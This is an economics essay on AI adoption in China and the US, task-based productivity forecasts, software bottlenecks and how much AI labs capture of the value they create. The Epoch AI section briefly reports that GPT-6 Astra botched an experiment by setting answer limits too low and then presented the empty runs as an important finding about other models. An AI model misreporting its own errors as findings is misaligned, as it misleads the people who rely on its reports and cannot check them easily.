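The Chinese government wants the share to rise much further. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published targets for the AI Plus programme. Use of "intelligent terminals", agents and similar applications is meant to exceed 70 per cent of its potential by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 AI is supposed to have reshaped the whole economy. Provinces write their own plans, and several give firms vouchers that cover part of their computing bills.

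The targets are easier to meet than they look. An intelligent terminal can be a phone, a car or a pair of glasses with AI built in, so the country will make much of the required progress simply as people replace old phones. Those purchases don't change how factories work. But officials across the country can see from the targets what their superiors want, which may matter more than the percentages.

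Graylin, who wants American strategy to cover more than the race for the best model, describes Chinese companies as deploying "good enough" AI at massive scale. His evidence includes China's 54 per cent share of the world's new industrial robots. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements and need no AI, so this figure is weak evidence of present use. It is better evidence of where AI could spread next, because a plant full of sensors and programmable machines is easier to hand over to AI than one without them. Production is also where American firms use AI least.

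The approach also relies on cheap open-weight models. Graylin says leading Chinese models are priced at about a tenth of American ones, though CAISI found a much smaller saving when it compared models of similar ability. Openness may matter as much as price, because a bank or a state-owned manufacturer can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there. Z.AI earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue from such installations. Counts of chatbot visits miss nearly all of this use, so both Microsoft's figure and the official one could leave out some of China's deepest use of AI. The size of any omission is unknown.

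### What holds adoption back

Many firms see no use for AI. When the US Census Bureau first asked firms detailed questions about AI, in the winter of 2023–24, most of those with no plans to adopt it said it did not apply to their business. Demand may be weaker still in China, where a smaller share of workers do the desk work that today's models handle best. About 40 per cent of Chinese workers are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with more than 60 per cent of American workers, according to World Bank figures cited by Graylin. Wages are also lower in China, so saving an hour of work is worth less. The Chinese lab MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from sales to foreign developers, which is consistent with a home market where few customers pay much.

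Missing skills and old software hold back firms that do want AI. In the European Central Bank's survey, firms named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, as Ding's theory would predict, followed by systems that did not work together. Disconnected systems are a particular problem for China if its firms still lag in cloud computing, because an agent can do little with records spread across separate programs and machines.

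Small firms have fewer people to spare for this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between December 2025 and May 2026 use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. Part of the difference arises because a big firm has more departments in which somebody might use AI.

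Regulation is a less convincing explanation than one might expect, at least for light use. American health care has many rules on privacy and licensing, yet AI use in health care and social assistance was above average, at 27.6 per cent in early October, according to Kent Applied. Letting a model diagnose patients might require a new licence, but using one to draft a letter to an insurer does not. China regulates the models themselves and, as Graylin notes, reviews them before public release. This delays new models but gives cautious state-owned firms some assurance about the ones that pass.

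Public distrust of AI is generally strongest where people use it most. Patterson cites a global Ipsos survey that asked people how AI would affect their own country's economy over the next few years. The most pessimistic countries were all advanced economies, and the most optimistic were emerging ones. Yet in Microsoft's second-quarter figures, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the richer Global North used AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. One comparison within the rich world better fits the expectation that people who trust AI more also use it more. Trust in AI is about 67 per cent in the UAE, the world leader in adoption, and 32 per cent in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*.

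Distrust of AI seems to stop few people from using chatbots. It does more damage through the kind of political backlash Schneider fears, and some American states have already begun to resist new data centres. The Chinese government tries to shape public attitudes to AI with technology fairs and even robot-fighting tournaments.

### Does the United States build AI better than it uses it?

The title of an August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, states a popular view. The main evidence for it is Microsoft's ranking, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* also concludes that leading in innovation is not enough. Use is uneven within the United States too, averaging 32.9 per cent in metropolitan counties and well below that in rural ones, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution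 remains uneven*. Microsoft sells AI and would profit from closing these gaps, but it would profit just as much from wider use in Norway, so it has no clear reason to rank the United States low.

In the Atlanta survey, which supplied the American answers for Yotzov and colleagues, AI use among American firms was 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for their four countries together. Unless the two figures are weighted differently, American firms are ahead of the average for the other three countries, although Microsoft ranks the people of Britain and Australia above Americans in AI use. American programmers and large companies may well be among the heaviest users of AI anywhere, while many other Americans don't use it.

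Measuring AI use as a share of the population also favors small countries. A third of working-age Americans is more than 70 million people, about seven times the number of users in the UAE and Singapore combined. Both the total number of users and the kind of work they do with AI matter for national power. But if Americans used AI as widely as Singaporeans do, nearly 70 million more of them would be using it. The United States therefore uses AI less widely than its lead in models and chips would allow, though "bad at using it" is too harsh.

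### Faster than the internet?

By late 2025 Microsoft called AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*. American survey data support the claim for light use. In their Real-Time Population Survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The personal computer reached about 20 per cent three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and the internet about 30 per cent three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

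The comparison somewhat favors AI, because anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free within a minute. A computer cost a family thousands of dollars, and getting online required buying a modem and paying a monthly fee.

Generative AI's lead over the computer in adoption is smaller at work. About 25 per cent of American workers used a computer in their jobs in 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, and about 37 per cent did in 1989. Generative AI passed 40 per cent in three years. But only 12 per cent of workers used it daily in November 2025, while a bookkeeper who had a computer in 1984 probably used it most days. Measured by daily users, generative AI was probably no further along than the computer had been at the same age, and perhaps behind it. The computer did have a head start, because offices were using computers before IBM's PC.

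Counting users will become less informative as agents spread, because one engineer can leave 20 of them working unattended. Agents' pull requests on GitHub rose 28-fold in ten months, far faster than any count of people or firms has grown. There is little sign yet of agents spreading like this outside software. If American firms keep adopting AI at the pace of the past year, half of them will be using it in at least one business function towards the end of 2029, including firms that use it only to write advertisements.

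## Why better models need not mean much more output

When a firm adopts AI, national output rises only if the AI makes a worthwhile part of the firm's work cheaper or better. Economists add up these gains across a country with a short formula, which helps explain why a better model can raise output a lot in one case and hardly at all in another.

### From tasks to national output

Economists who study automation often describe an economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email, checking an invoice or welding a joint. AI makes some tasks cheaper and leaves others as they were. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, turns those savings into a figure for the whole economy. In its simplest form, if a task accounts for a certain share of all costs and a new technology makes it slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by that share times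 the percentage saved. For AI, this becomes

gain in productivity ≈ (cost share of the tasks AI can help with) × (share of those tasks in which firms use it) × (average saving).

The logic is that costs reflect what workers and machines could produce elsewhere. If certain tasks take up 5 per cent of an economy's resources and AI frees 30 per cent of those, then 1.5 per cent of all resources can go into something else, and output can rise by about as much. The theorem assumes that the freed resources are put to other productive use. If an office worker finishes at three instead of five and spends the last two hours reading the news, output stays the same. The formula is also accurate only for small changes, because a large one would alter the cost shares.

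In the example below, AI can at first help with tasks that make up 20 per cent of costs. Firms use it in a quarter of those tasks and save 30 per cent each time.

| | Tasks AI can help with | Adoption | Saving | Gain | Added to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.5% | |
| Better model, same tasks | 20% | 25% | 40% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| Old model, twice the adoption | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.0% | 1.5 points |
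| Better model, more tasks | 60% | 25% | 40% | 6.0% | 4.5 points |

A better model that only does the same tasks more cheaply adds a third as much to a country's output as using the old model twice as widely would. But if the new model can do work that the old one could not, a rival with only the old model would have to use it in every suitable task to keep up (20% × 100% × 30% = 6%).

But a better model alone does not produce those 4.5 points, because the last row also assumes that firms use AI in 15 per cent of all work, up from 5 per cent in the first. Until hospitals and warehouses that had no use for the old model adopt the new one, the country's output rises by 2 per cent instead of 6.

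Recent releases seem to have added mostly difficult tasks to the range that models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post on the thezvi blog, found Anthropic's newest public model not much better than its Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended the new model for hard, complex or long work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think many tasks already cannot justify the price of such a model. Their test therefore covers fields like chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government and real estate. If they are right, each new model matters a great deal to a few industries and little to the rest of the economy.

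### Acemoglu's forecast and later ones

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the formula to forecast how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years, in a paper later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with tasks worth about 20 per cent of the economy, and that firms would find it profitable in 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. Experiments with early AI tools suggested that they saved 27 per cent of labour costs, which came to 14.4 per cent of total costs because labour makes up only a little over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 per cent because the experiments had covered fairly easy tasks.

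The inputs are now out of date. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, where firms usually had to pay for custom-built systems, whereas anyone can use a chatbot. In the survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, executives who used AI regularly already spent nearly 4 per cent of their working week using it. The 4.6 per cent forecast for 2034 therefore looks low, although time spent using AI is not the same as the share of work it makes cheaper. The savings estimate was also based on chatbots that could not carry out a task over many steps.

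Later forecasts are much higher. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected the gains in 65 American industries and concluded that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. At that rate, productivity would rise by 9.4 per cent over a decade, 14 times Acemoglu's figure. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 per cent, firms would have to use AI in about two thirds of the economy to achieve that gain.

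Filippucci and colleagues also studied the Baumol effect, a drag on growth. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper but does nothing for plumbing, plumbing gradually takes up a larger share of spending, and the economy's average productivity grows more slowly. They found that the effect stays small if buyers readily switch to what has become cheaper or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

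Jason Furman, a former White House economist, made a similar forecast in July 2026. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) that annual growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, could rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent, and dismissed Silicon Valley's hopes of 10 per cent. An extra percentage point a year would still make the country about a tenth richer after a decade than it would otherwise be.

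### Bottlenecks

The savings from AI can shrink before they leave the office. Suppose a company needs 100 hours to deliver a new software feature. Its staff spend 40 of them writing code and the other 60 agreeing on what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. If AI speeds up only the writing, the company gets the following results:

| Speed of writing code | Hours per feature | Features from the same staff time |
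|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 times as fast | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 times as fast | 64 | 1.56 |
| 100 times as fast | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| Instant | 60 | 1.67 |

The first doubling helps more than the later jump from ten times to a hundred times. After that, only a model that can take over some of the other 60 hours makes much difference. The table's figures also depend on people who used to write code being able to help with everything else. If the reviewers are a separate team with no time to spare, faster writing gives them a longer queue.

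The gains reported for new models are often in the part of the work that was already fast. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks such as filling in forms and updating customer records. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for its predecessor, and its score rose from 65.7 to 72.6 per cent. A clerk who leaves the model to work alone gains no working time from the speedup, and at that score still has to check the results.

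### Two studies of programmers

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers use AI heavily and leave records of every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three types of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

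| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so the two are poor substitutes. If both carry equal weight and start at 1, such an elasticity gives

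output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent.

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, while all three types of tool together raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Releases are a crude measure, since one with twice as many new features still counts as one. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign in four large app marketplaces that release counts were missing extra value. Developers launched more new apps from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

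A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm of this kind from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month to remove the general trend.

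The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues credit AI with a smaller increase, to 1.46 times. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. Heavy users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people used AI more. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller rise could be chance.

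Anthropic released three new models during the study period, and the lead of AI users over non-users at the firm did not measurably grow after any of them. This is only limited evidence that practice matters more than model quality. After the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. The share of pull requests written by AI also rose fastest after the second release, so a better model may have helped by leading people to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that the gains did follow the timing of major model launches.

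The bottleneck at this firm was code review, and the firm got past it by relying less on human reviewers and more on automated review. Each reviewer's load still doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with human comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to undo more changes than before, although some software faults take years to surface. Managers can therefore remove a bottleneck if they are willing to trust a machine with the slow step or to skip it. A software company can make that decision in a month, but a hospital or an aircraft maker has good reasons for being unable to move that fast.

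### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Reviewers remain necessary partly because models still make mistakes that a careful employee would not. Most benchmarks measure this poorly, so Epoch AI gave six models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. In October 2026 the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the scores were 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

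In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. A manager who has seen this once will check everything, and the checking uses up much of the time saved. If a report takes an analyst ten hours, and repairing a model's draft takes seven, the saving is 30 per cent. If a better model cuts the repairs to six hours, the saving rises to 40 per cent. Once the analyst can use the draft without reading it closely, the saving jumps to nearly 100 per cent.

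So steady progress in models could bring little economic gain for a while and then a lot at once, as one task after another crosses the threshold. Epoch AI has seen one task, making basic charts, cross it. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed the task from the test. Removing mastered tasks also makes the headline result less damning, because models will always be failing at the tasks that remain.

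### The case for much larger gains

Bottlenecks limit output only while people must do some of the steps. If AI can do a share s of the work instantly, output from the same human time can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. With 40 per cent of the work automated, the limit is 1.67, as in the software example. With 90 per cent it is 10, and with 99 per cent it is 100. Automating the last few steps therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first few, and it requires a better model rather than wider use of an old one.

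There are signs that models are starting to do whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. When the test came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, about twice the rate of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. This is better evidence for large gains than any count of lines of code, because a finished project has passed through every stage. Still, Fable 5 failed on about five projects in six, and freelance projects come with a written brief, so somebody has already decided what the customer needs.

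Research could matter even more than whole jobs. Processing invoices more cheaply raises output once, while faster research raises its growth every year. Suppose new ideas add 1 per cent a year to productivity, and AI makes research 50 per cent faster. The extra 0.5 percentage points a year would overtake the 1.5 per cent in the first row of the worked example after three years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu's forecast for setting such effects aside, and argues that a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. AI may also speed up AI research.

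Models can now do original research of the highest order in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). No number of people using the models of 2024 would have achieved this, so it is a clear case where a model's quality matters more than how widely it is used. But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks. A computer can check a proof, and nobody needs a laboratory, a patient or a permit. A new drug must still go through years of trials, however quickly a model designs it. Mathematical results also earn almost nothing at first, so years can pass before they affect output.

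Epoch AI built these ideas into *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to take over a larger share of tasks. Output then rises, and part of it pays for more chips, so a country can in effect build more workers. Hulten's formula has no such loop, since it takes the list of tasks as given and adds up the savings once. *GATE* also includes the extra cost of expanding quickly and "semi-endogenous" growth, which means that growth comes from research but each advance takes more effort than the last.

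*GATE* lets users choose the assumptions, so its results don't show which assumptions are right. The important unknown is how much compute it takes to automate the last and hardest tasks. If models can do those tasks in the next few years, forecasts of one extra percentage point of growth a year will prove much too low. If a small but necessary share of the work stays with people, the bottleneck arithmetic still applies. Evidence from software and freelance work fits the second case better, but the rate of automation on freelance projects rose sixfold between the test's release and July 2026, and it would be rash to assume that the rise will soon stop.

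### The productivity statistics of 2026

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic, but only at about its average rate since 1947. Revised figures in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) show that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947.

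The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the whole increase. Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, dates the acceleration to the middle of 2022 in an essay for the think tank EIG (2026). ChatGPT had not been released, and investment in AI was small relative to the economy. People were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates after the pandemic, which could have raised productivity by itself. Syverson adds that AI may be contributing now even if something else started the rise. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

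Others are more confident that AI has begun to show up in the productivity data. The economist Alex Imas had seen no sign of it in earlier data, but wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision in early 2026 showed some. Furman puts AI's total contribution since 2019 at perhaps 0.5 percentage points. American productivity rose by roughly 14 per cent in that time, so even by his estimate AI accounts for about a thirtieth of the rise. He thinks that perhaps a tenth of firms have already made large gains, and that most have yet to use AI on a large scale. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. Output per hour can rise even when total factor productivity falls, if workers have more equipment, including data centres.

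An effect of the expected size would be hard to see in any case. If AI had already delivered the full 1.5 per cent from the first row of the example, that would be less than 0.4 points a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT came out. BLS's first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the figure it published a month later, so an ordinary revision is nearly as large as the effect economists are looking for. Statisticians will also record too little output if they count the higher price of better software as inflation. Carollo and colleagues note that software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI.

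Company statements are not much help either. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, who like to hear it. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses (reported in Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, 2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 executives and traced their firms' gains mainly to innovation and higher demand (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). A formula that counts only savings on existing tasks would miss many of those gains.

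Comparing industries is more promising, since those that use AI most should speed up first. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector, which includes software, has grown much faster since generative AI appeared than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But the sector makes up about a twentieth of the economy, so an extra four percentage points of growth there would add only 0.2 points nationally. In manufacturing, where firms have found fewer uses for AI, productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the past year. This fits the pattern, but manufacturing productivity had barely grown since 2007, so its stagnation began long before a lack of AI could explain it.

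## Lab profits and economy-wide gains

If AI raises productivity, the country that uses it most may gain more than the country that sells it. A 1 per cent rise in the output of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, is worth $300 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). In the third quarter, the company made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

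The argument that using AI matters more than owning it depends on three claims: that innovators keep only a small part of the value they create, that competition between models pushes prices down, and that buyers in any country can then share the benefit. The comparison with OpenAI alone is a little unfair to the labs, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. The 1 per cent figure is also still a forecast. Furman estimates that AI has added half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019, which would be worth about $150 billion a year.

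### Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent

Innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001, according to the best-known estimate, from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment and risk. This measure suits a question about national gains because the same money and engineers could have earned a normal return elsewhere.

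Nordhaus estimated how much innovators keep at first by comparing profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming. If innovators kept most of the savings from better methods, margins would jump whenever productivity grew quickly. Margins rose only slightly, which implied that innovators initially kept 5 to 10 per cent of the savings, with a central estimate of 7 per cent. Imitation, expiring patents and better products then reduce that share. Nordhaus could not estimate how quickly from the same data, so he assumed the share falls by 20 per cent a year, which is consistent with how often companies let patents lapse.

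| Years since the innovation | Share of that year's benefit the innovator keeps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Society's benefit does not wear away, and it grows with the economy. Nordhaus assumed growth of 3 per cent a year and discounted future money at 10 per cent. A saving worth $100 in its first year is then worth 100 / (0.10 − 0.03), or $1,429, in today's money. The innovator's part starts at $7 and also shrinks by 20 per cent a year, so it is worth only 7 / (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or $26. In general,

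share kept = a × (r − g) / (r − g + d),

where a is the initial share, r the discount rate, g the growth rate and d the rate of erosion. With these inputs the formula gives 1.8 per cent, slightly below the published figure. Rounding probably explains the difference, because Nordhaus's eight estimates of the initial share average 8.3 per cent, which gives 2.2. Across all his estimates the result ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent.

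The figure is an average over very different industries. Drug companies with patents keep much more of the gains, and farmers keep very little. Nordhaus expected information businesses to do badly, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Investors in the late 1990s had expected the opposite, and the value of computer, software and internet companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. That rise would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains from faster innovation. At 7 per cent, the same gains justified a rise of about $410 billion.

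A frontier lab could start with far more than 7 per cent and still end up with little. Suppose it initially keeps half the value of each advance, and rivals halve that share every eight months, roughly DeepSeek's lag as measured by CAISI. The erosion rate d is then about 1.04, and the lab's share of the total benefit is 3.2 per cent. If erosion were only 0.2, as in Nordhaus's data, the share would be 13 per cent. How much labs keep therefore depends heavily on how fast rivals catch up, and a high margin today is a poor guide to it.

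Nordhaus's estimate is less helpful for judging how much of the gains from its inventions a country keeps. He compared American productivity with American profits, but some benefits of American inventions went abroad, and foreign inventions raised American productivity.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

Economists have tried to measure AI's consumer surplus directly, meaning the value people get from it beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They calculated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50 for the month, which gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion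 in July 2026, because the number of users had grown even though the value per user had fallen slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus with a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on AI tools in 2025. On those figures, consumers keep more than 90 per cent of the value. Collis and Brynjolfsson had found a similar result for 2024, with $97 billion of surplus and about $7 billion of American revenue, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

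The direction of the estimate is believable, but its size depends on a minority of users who value chatbots highly. The median user would give up chatbots for about $11 a month. If everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, hardly more than the revenue. The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go without a chatbot. But the estimate could also be too low, because the calculation caps valuations at $500 and 12 per cent of users refused even that.

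A bigger problem is that the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, which make up most of Anthropic's revenue. Total lab revenue is no longer small compared with $183 billion. But a fair comparison would also include businesses' gains, which the survey captures only partly, through people who use chatbots at work.

The survey also supports the idea that competition protects users. People who used several chatbots valued AI no more than people who used one, and their valuations didn't clearly depend on which one they used. Someone who wants $124 to give up every chatbot may therefore want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT alone, which is the only chatbot OpenAI can charge for.

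All this surplus makes people better off but doesn't make their country much more powerful, because little of it appears in GDP and governments can't tax the value people get from free answers. Gains that raise output matter most for national power.

### Does competition push prices down?

In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the labs are wrong to bet that the best model captures the value. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but a company that buys answers from a language model can change supplier by editing its settings. Cheap open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge. The essay compares MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to chip makers, which have few competitors, and to firms that manage to reorganise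 their work.

In August 2026 Z.AI, which Chinese sources call Zhipu, put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, at half price and released the weights the same day. Zhang reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that 12 other companies were offering the model a day later and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices than Z.AI. Z.AI's share of the traffic to its own model fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days, while total use of the model rose by 17 per cent. Users gained and Z.AI lost most of the business, much faster than anything in Nordhaus's data.

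By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, raised their combined annualized revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, even though cheap Chinese models were available the whole time. ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) estimates gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 65 per cent for Anthropic, 45 for DeepSeek, 26 for Z.AI and 18 for MiniMax. One explanation, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best one because they can see the difference in what they get done. Interconnects expects a few closed labs to share the top of the market, much as a few companies share cloud computing. It expects open models to create more value in total, spread over many firms.

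Both views fit the price data. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, CNAS, 2026) points out that leading models have become much better while the price of using them has stayed fairly steady. The price of any given level of ability has therefore dropped steeply. A lab can charge a premium for a few months, until a newer closed model and an open-weight equivalent arrive. A country has to pay that premium only if it needs the newest model, because models a few months older are cheap.

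Gertz and Kilcrease leave open how much of the market "good enough" models will take, but they are surer about chips. In its 2025 financial year Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion and kept 56 per cent of it, about $73 billion, as net profit. So the argument that owners gain little applies much better to labs than to their suppliers. Because Nvidia is American, the United States could keep a good part of the profits from AI even if its labs never made any. Taiwan and South Korea, which make the processors and much of the memory, would keep some too.

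### Ten times China's revenue

The labs of the two main rivals earn very different amounts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms at about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Zhang gives the breakdown for September 2026:

| Company | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
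| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.AI | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out revenue such as what makers of AI-generated short dramas spend on advertisements on Douyin, ByteDance's video app. Adjusting for these differences would not come close to closing the tenfold gap.

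The revenue gap is a much weaker guide to how much each country benefits. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites a comparison by the research firm Rhodium Group, in which most leading Chinese models completed a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50 and the most expensive Claude models for $2 to $4. At a tenth of the American price, $11 billion buys about as many tasks as $110 billion. The Chinese models may be doing easier tasks or producing worse results, but we would expect low revenue if customers were getting a bargain.

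Many of those customers are outside China, and much of their money never reaches a Chinese lab. Zhang cites an estimate that DeepSeek receives only 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models. If DeepSeek earns $1 billion a year and the estimate is about right, other companies earn more than $10 billion from running its models, as much as the six Chinese firms combined earn from AI. These companies include American cloud providers, which have usually paid the original lab nothing. European firms benefit too. Siemens is among those that have tried Chinese open-weight models in their own systems, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

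Chinese labs are now trying to keep more of the gains from their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked American clouds for a share of up to 30 per cent. It may have trouble enforcing the licence, because American copyright generally requires a human author and a model's weights come from an automatic procedure.

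### What a country gets from owning the labs

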